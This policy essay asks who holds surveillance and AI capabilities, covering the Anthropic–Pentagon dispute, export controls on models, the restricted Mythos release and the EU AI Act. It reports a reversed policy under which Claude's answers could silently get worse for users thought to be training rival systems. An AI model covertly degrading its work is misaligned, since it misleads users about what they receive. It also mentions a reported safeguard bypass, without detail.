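When a firm owns a system and a government has authority over the firm, either might be the holder. Suppose the national police ask the company in the imaginary town of 50,000 people to search its camera footage for everyone who attended a protest. The company employs the only people who can run the search, but the police can ask a judge to punish it for refusing. If the company agrees, nobody finds out which of them could have overruled the other. We learn more from disputes, at least four of which have become public since the start of 2025.

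### Hubs, panopticons and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) presents the best-known theory of how states use private networks. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few members become hubs that carry most of the traffic. These hubs are very hard to replace because everyone would have to move at once.

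One example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks exchange payment instructions. It connected about 500 firms in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions by 2016. Linking every pair of those institutions directly would take about 60 million connections, while linking each one to a hub takes 11,000. The banks wanted a cheap and secure service, but they also created an organisation that handles all its members' messages and can exclude any member.

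States can exploit a hub in two ways. In the *panopticon effect*, a state collects information from the traffic passing through the hub. In the *chokepoint effect*, a state stops others from using the hub or penalises them for it.

A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over a network's hub to obtain its data or cut off its users. It also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the order. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needed European cooperation to use it fully. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

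Farrell and Newman expected the United States to be able to watch internet traffic but not to cut other countries off, because no US institution had the power to require it. They added that such limits can change when a government sees a new threat. They focus mainly on how states use hubs that companies have built for profit, so they say less about companies that resist a state or use a hub for their own purposes.

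### Satellite images for Ukraine

On 7 March 2025, the American satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's accounts on a government portal for sharing commercial satellite images. President Trump and President Zelensky had argued in the Oval Office a week earlier, and the United States had since paused military aid and intelligence sharing. After the two governments held talks in Jeddah on 11 March, the United States resumed the aid and intelligence sharing, and Ukraine regained access to the images.

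This was a chokepoint effect, but it required almost no legal power. The US government had bought the images and was sharing them through its own portal, so it could stop sharing them without ordering Maxar to do anything. Ukraine could still use images from other suppliers, including the Finnish company ICEYE. Russian forces advanced in the Kursk region during the same days, but the US government had also withheld other intelligence, so it's hard to say how much difference the missing images made.

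### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

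Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and there seems to be no public report that it restored the services it withdrew. But the *Guardian* also reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore forced the unit to change suppliers but probably didn't end the surveillance.

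No state had ordered Microsoft to act. Israel had no authority over a data centre in the Netherlands, and the governments with authority over Microsoft or its buildings left the decision to the company. Firms can evidently create chokepoint effects by themselves, and may do so against a state's own intelligence service. However, Microsoft acted only after pressure from journalists and its own employees, and it said its review had not looked at the stored recordings because of its customer privacy commitments.

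### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US government was about what a state may do with a model it already has. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, on terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

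- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", or else to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for some to phase them out. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
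- In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Hegseth's order to contractors resembled the American sanctions on Iran that Farrell and Newman describe, which also punished outside companies for dealing with the target. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

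The courts have reached different conclusions because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, along with the president's ban and the order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. In the majority's view, that definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore continue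 to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

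The two courts also disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and can't read what officials type into it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use models that "remain trapped in amber".

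Officials who had a copy of Claude could probably direct it more or less as they liked, whatever they had agreed to, and in that sense they held the capability. SpaceX never gave Ukraine's army that independence. But the Pentagon would likely depend on Anthropic again whenever it wanted a better model, which in AI means every few months.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, while those lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it had a licence. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities at scale, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone. CFR points out that some of the people who had built the models were also foreign nationals.

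The government's reasons are disputed. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that such a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computers, but also sells its own models. Others attribute the order to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company, or see it as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute.

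About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press. Both models returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), after being unavailable to most customers for 19 days.

This case goes further than Farrell and Newman expected in 2019. The United States cut foreigners off from an online service without passing a new law. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters are not new, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Export controls on AI had previously dealt almost entirely with chips, and Lawfare describes this as the first time they were used to control access to a model.

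The legal basis may be weak. According to Harvard Law Review, export law is a strained fit, partly because someone with access to an online model has only potential access to answers it hasn't yet generated. But Anthropic complied at once, so the power was effective whether or not a court would have upheld it.

OpenAI had received no such order, but on 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. An executive order earlier that month had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the government's framework for reviewing new models is now voluntary in name only.

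By mid-October the government had still not published that framework, and Conner could not establish which models it covers. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Four days before the June order, Heath (2026) had warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the administration's approach rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. In Farrell and Newman's terms, domestic institutions are supposed to limit what a state can do with a hub, but they can't do this very well if only the government and a few companies have read the rules.

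### How governments depend on firms

The US government could hurt Anthropic badly, but it had trouble doing without the company. In the same statement, Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a betrayal and required it to keep serving his department for up to six months. The day after he signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

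In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month, despite the president's ban. She took all this as evidence that officials didn't really think Anthropic was a saboteur, but it is equally good evidence that they needed its products.

Security rules make suppliers harder to replace. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months of vetting, so if no other AI company had been cleared and a new one had needed just as long, a six-month phase-out would have left the Pentagon without a supplier for a year. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government depended heavily on having a leading AI company as a supplier, but much less on that company being Anthropic.

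This probably explains why the Pentagon was willing to exclude Anthropic. It has been far more cautious with SpaceX, which has no close substitute. A government's authority over a company is less useful when punishing the company would disable the government's own satellites or software.

The Defense Production Act might let the US government compel a supplier instead of replacing it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but didn't, so the courts haven't had to decide whether it could force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejects, or to train a new one. Compulsion would also be risky, because officials who don't trust a company to build a model willingly have even less reason to trust what its engineers would build under orders.

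### Who decides inside a provider

"Anthropic refused" means that a few people decided to refuse. The company's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how few people make such decisions. *Fortune* describes the share structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters put to shareholders, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. If every other shareholder voted for Anthropic to accept a surveillance contract, that company could outvote them.

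The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this won't reduce their voting power. They lose control only if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, so as few as three people could cast the deciding vote.

This structure makes it easier to turn down profitable work. An ordinary listed company that gave up billions of dollars over two contract terms might soon face an investor revolt. But the structure would also protect the founders if they wanted to do something much worse than refuse a contract. The trust is the main internal check, because the directors it elects could dismiss the chief executive. Its power has no end date, although it can be amended, and the public does not elect the trustees.

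Like many companies, Anthropic is controlled by its founders, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check that many founder-led companies lack. Still, a government that relies on such a company depends on a handful of people, and so does anyone who hopes the company will resist the government.

### Whether firms should be able to refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that such decisions belong to the president and the American people. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can replace Anthropic's founders. A company with the power to block unlawful spying might also block good requests, such as a lawful search for a kidnapped child.

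Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to it becoming a critical supplier while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the system will work when they need it. The appeals court shared this fear, and Musk's order to cut Starlink around Kherson shows that it has a basis.

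Supporters of refusal reply that "lawful" is too weak a standard. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can already buy location records without a warrant, and AI lets them analyse everyone's. Until legislators update the law, a company's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left. Refusal also preserves some of the protection the public has because rulers need other people's cooperation.

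Many outsiders supported Anthropic, including the ACLU and CDT in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported it in a personal capacity, according to the court record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, was concerned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would know it had to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat itself.

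A provider's refusal protects the public only if every other capable provider also refuses. Suppose a government wants software to search everyone's messages, and each capable provider has an independent 50% chance of refusing to build it. The chance that the government can't get the software is 50% with one provider and $0.5^4$, or about 6%, with four. If seeing one company punished reduces each provider's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all four refuse falls to 0.16%.

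A company's refusal is therefore most effective at protecting the public when the company has a monopoly, which is also when its power over the government is hardest to justify. Competition makes both the protection and the power much smaller. Anthropic was close to being in a competitive market. Its refusal led the Pentagon to change suppliers and started a public argument about surveillance, but it didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI.

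How a company refuses also matters. Anthropic wrote its two limits into a contract that the Pentagon could reject, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. That is much easier to defend than secretly cutting off an army during an offensive. Michael says Anthropic's leaders raised the idea in December 2025 of requiring officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If the two sides had adopted it, the distinction would have been less clear, because the company's executives would have been ruling on individual operations, quite possibly while they were under way.

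Companies can also drop their own limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and the people protected by the remaining two have no legal right to make it keep them. Even a company that keeps its limits may not know when a customer is breaking its terms. Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was storing, and Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Either company could enforce its limits better by monitoring its customers, but few governments would accept a private firm holding a record of what their armies and intelligence agencies were doing.

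## Whether the capabilities are safer in few hands

A company's refusal to supply something dangerous works best when nobody else can supply it. Some people argue similarly that powerful technology in general should stay with a few holders. A handful of careful organisations might never misuse it, but at least one of millions of users almost certainly would.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks this was luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation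 that invents it.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

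The part of his argument that concerns surveillance has four premises:

1. Some future technology will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, whatever the cost to themselves.
3. Secrecy, punishment and control of materials wouldn't stop enough of them.
4. Watching everyone closely, and intervening in time, would.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom suggests that even if changing people's minds halved the number of such people, the risk might fall by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one person would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

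Economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the first premise. He says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive over time, and he warns that reasoning from extreme cases makes bad policy. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger is already growing, but a single unlucky invention could create the danger without any earlier trend. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

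Whether the third premise holds depends on the technology. Scientists elsewhere tend to rediscover secrets, and nobody could confiscate a material as common as glass. But some dangerous work needs scarce equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. That would concentrate one service without requiring anyone to watch the whole population.

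For the fourth premise, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global output. It would take years to build, but an attack might come with only hours or days of warning, so a state that waited for the danger to appear would be too late.

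Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build this system. He says it could protect despots from rebellion, and even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next. A world government would add a single point of failure. Surveillance would also do little about a technology that gives states a reason to strike first, and it could make wars between them worse.

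Bostrom's argument does not quite support a monopoly either. He calls for stopping only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system will operate, and each decision-maker gets only the information they need. The system could therefore cover everyone without a single party controlling it, although Bostrom leaves open how likely this is in practice.

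### Inspecting and slowing a few companies

The practical case for few providers is that inspectors can visit five companies more easily than 5,000, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded.

Companies may also find it easier to slow down together if there are few of them. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five companies and 0.5% with 50.

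*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes inspection and a slowdown. Outside evaluators would get the same sort of access as employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei doesn't argue for having few companies, but his plan would be much harder to carry out with many.

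Rivals who agree to hold back their products can also protect themselves from newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat", and notes that the heads of several rival AI companies endorsed the idea within hours. Their quick agreement is evidence for both sides, since it suggests that a small group can coordinate and that its members may benefit from doing so.

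So far the slowdown has been small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If so, having only a few companies in one country isn't enough to make the risk that small.

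### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, which it announced in April 2026 but didn't release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes giving access to eleven outside partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model.

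Mythos's ability to find security flaws could help attackers as much as defenders. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement leaked before the launch warned of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

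In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen the release date for safety or financial reasons.

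Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September versions as one model with different safeguards, and TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that organisations still had to apply for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Opinions on the original restriction differed. Software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the industry needed time to prepare. Commenters quoted by InfoQ (2026) wondered whether the restriction was marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a far weaker model, on safety grounds. The 10,000 flaws make it hard to believe that marketing was the full explanation. But that number doesn't show how many flaws the partners had repaired or how many attacks the restriction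 prevented.

The complaint that one company chose who could protect themselves first is harder to answer. A water company outside the programme had to wait, however vulnerable it was. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which already run much of the world's cloud computing and most of its phones and PCs, gained a tool that could also help them break into other people's systems. Anthropic had a good reason to include them, because one repair to their software can protect a very large number of people. But including them also strengthened organisations that already had a great deal of sensing and influence capability.

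### Private gatekeepers and the default path

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski agrees that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work with the best models and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude's answers could silently get worse if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have been the one to decide.

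Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could look for mistakes and challenge established practice, and he wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons to make the same scrutiny possible for AI. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that people survive and can study, but much less so for Bostrom's black ball, which allows no second attempt. Konwinski doesn't call for unconditional openness, though, so he and the defenders of restriction disagree mostly about who should set the limits.

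In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Barak worries that concentration could be the "default path". Making AI more intelligent takes ever more computing power, data and electricity, which few organisations can afford. Concentration could therefore happen without anyone deciding that it was safer, and the winners would then mainly use the safety argument to justify keeping what they had.

Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the dangers are real. He also accepts that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era and the terrorists the NSA was tracking when Snowden worked there were real, but he thinks the loss of freedom wasn't worth it in either case. The comparison holds only to the extent that one doubts Bostrom's first premise, since no Soviet spy could have killed 15% of humanity. Barak also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and this concern applies even if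 Bostrom's premise is true. Whoever gained control during an emergency would have to decide when it was over.

A guardian that holds these capabilities may be a greater threat than the attackers it is meant to stop. A system that can find every bomb-maker before they act can also find every protest organiser, which would give its holder the power that the argument from abuse warns about.

### Letting the watched watch back

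*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of science fiction writer David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, proposes a different protection. Brin describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can view any street camera, and there are also cameras in police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the streets. An officer arresting a shoplifter in the second city follows the rules carefully because thousands of people may be watching.

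Brin assumes that cameras will spread regardless of the law, so the only question left is who can use them. He admits that his second city has unsolved problems. A stalker could follow someone home, people might start wearing masks, and nobody has settled when to allow cameras indoors.

Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Privacy and Power* (2008), argues that sharing information equally doesn't help when power is unequal. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases for you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier would therefore put cameras on police and officials but not on everyone else.

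He gives the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording helped because a court was willing to act on it. If the police had also controlled the judges, Crespo could have published it and still gone to prison for 15 years.

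Brin answers in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that privacy is a real human need, but that elites write the rules meant to protect it, and that these rules never work. He is right that rules need outside checking, which is a good reason to let the public see how officials use the cameras, but it doesn't show why the public needs to see everyone else. His proposal also covers only sensing, so residents could watch an engineer shut off their water but couldn't turn it back on.

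### One monitor, five rivals or everyone

A hypothetical city of a million people has a system that can follow anyone through the streets and also controls the water supply. The city could give the system to one monitor with 200 staff, to five rival monitors with 200 staff each, or to every resident. One person in 10,000 would use it to stalk somebody, and one in a million would wreck the water supply. The head of each monitor has a 1% chance per year of using the system against critics. If there are five monitors, each of the other four has a 50% chance of exposing the abuse.

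| | One monitor | Five rival monitors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of stalkers with access | 0.02 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance that somebody with access would wreck the water supply | 0.02% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Chance per year of abuse by a monitor's head that nobody exposes | 1% | 0.3% | Low, if residents can watch the officials |

Giving everyone access to these capabilities would almost guarantee stalking and make an attack on the water supply likely. Burglars could also see where the police were. But officials would find it very hard to follow their critics in secret.

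Letting only one organisation run the monitoring system keeps it away from nearly all stalkers and saboteurs. That organisation may also be the best at stopping plots, because it can compare all the evidence, while five rivals might each hold one piece and not share it. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody else can see what the organisation's head is doing.

With five monitors, any of the five heads might abuse the system, but each has four rivals who could expose the abuse. Unexposed abuse is rarer than with one monitor only if each rival has more than about a one-in-three chance of exposing it. If the chance is 20%, unexposed abuse is about twice as common. The rivals might also collude, or all answer to the same government, as China's many face-recognition suppliers do.

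The invented numbers matter less than whether they rise or fall as more people get access. Wider access raises the risk of harm that one person can do alone, but lowers the risk of harm that depends on nobody else being able to find out or object. The city could therefore leave the water controls with a few engineers while letting residents see who searched the cameras and why. That would give stalkers very little and still make it harder for officials to hide what they did.

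### Whether defence can keep up with attack

How long access should stay narrow depends partly on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. Repairing 10,000 flaws within six months would mean fixing about 385 a week, and owners would still have to install the updates. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, so wider access becomes an advantage if defenders catch up. But if each new model finds flaws faster than people can repair the old ones, a temporary restriction could become permanent.

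Defence may be much harder outside computing. Developers can protect software by sending out an update, but a vaccine can take months to develop and distribute. Bostrom thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons.

It also matters how many people an attack requires and how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a pathogen, a single successful team could kill billions, and the case for close monitoring would be far stronger.

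A restriction also has to last long enough to be useful. Open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is close to the lower end of Anthropic's forecast for its rivals. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but probably not to repair the control systems of every water company.

The case for keeping these capabilities in few hands depends on whether outsiders can check and overrule whoever holds them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it did so voluntarily and could send them away unless a law or contract prevents it.

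## Rules on what a holder may observe and do

A city can leave its street cameras with one company and still forbid that company to track protesters. A rule like this might come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy. It works only if someone would notice a breach and someone could punish it, and it lasts only until someone with the authority to change it does.

### The EU's bans

The European Union's AI Act bans nine uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, dates the first eight bans to February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who haven't consented. A company that breaks this ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The other eight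 bans carry the same maximum fine.

Five of the nine practices prohibited by Article 5 of the Act, *Prohibited AI practices*, deal most directly with sensing and influence. Each prohibition has conditions that leave a good deal of conduct outside it.

| Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Persuasion that leaves people able to make an informed decision; manipulation that does little harm |
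| Gathering face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database | Gathering images of particular people |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | Predicting where crimes will happen; helping officers assess objective evidence |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Doing so elsewhere, or for medical or safety reasons |
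| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three listed purposes; searches of recorded footage |

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that a ban applies only if all its conditions are met. This makes the ban on manipulation hard to use in politics. If a provider copied the experiment by Velez and colleagues and had its assistant secretly argue against basic income for eight weeks, a regulator could probably show that this was deceptive. It would also have to show that the campaign appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and was likely to cause significant harm. The hidden campaign in the experiment had only a small effect, and it's debatable whether a changed opinion on a welfare payment harms anyone. Bundesnetzagentur's examples are much clearer cases, such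 as a chatbot that promotes self-harm or a scam aimed at older people.

Someone would also have to discover the campaign. Users see only their own conversations, so the best evidence would be the provider's instructions to its model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to leading models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

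Police may use live face recognition to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing this. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete everything. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly reports based on the totals.

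The police can't use facial recognition on a rally of 5,000 people as it happens just to learn who is there. But they could run the same software on a recording the next morning without breaching this ban, which covers only "real-time" use. The Act classes these later searches as high-risk, which brings other obligations, but the police could end up with the same list of names. Intelligence agencies have more freedom, because the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

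No single government can repeal the bans, because an amendment needs approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of EU governments. Lawmakers added the ninth ban this way and could also remove one. A government that wanted to avoid a ban quickly would find it easier to describe its surveillance as a matter of national security.

### Government purchases of data in the United States

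American law restricts government agencies more when they demand data than when they buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a phone's location records. But an agency can often buy similar records without a judge's approval from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. ARI, a policy group, quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency as saying it does not read *Carpenter* "to require a judicial warrant" for commercially available data.

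Critics call this the data broker loophole. *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) says it turns the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, into "a mere suggestion".

Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on such data, according to RSN's *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access*. Their purchases include a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, and real-time tracking of phones. In February 2026 the Border Patrol also bought access to Clearview AI's database of more than 60 billion face images, which the company scraped from public sources. The EU bans the indiscriminate scraping used to build databases like this.

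Congress has come fairly close to ending these purchases. In the previous Congress, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with votes from both parties, as the Congressional Hispanic Caucus notes, but it never became law. A section of a newer bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* from Senator Ron Wyden's office, would bar "Federal law enforcement" from buying personal data from brokers. Representative Lofgren's office says the bill would ban such purchases by the whole federal government. The Defense Intelligence Agency isn't a law enforcement agency, so whether it could keep buying data would depend on the bill's definitions.

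A purchase ban should be easier to enforce than a ban on secret searches, because purchases leave contracts and invoices, though a classified budget could hide them. The ban wouldn't stop brokers from collecting the records or selling them to companies.

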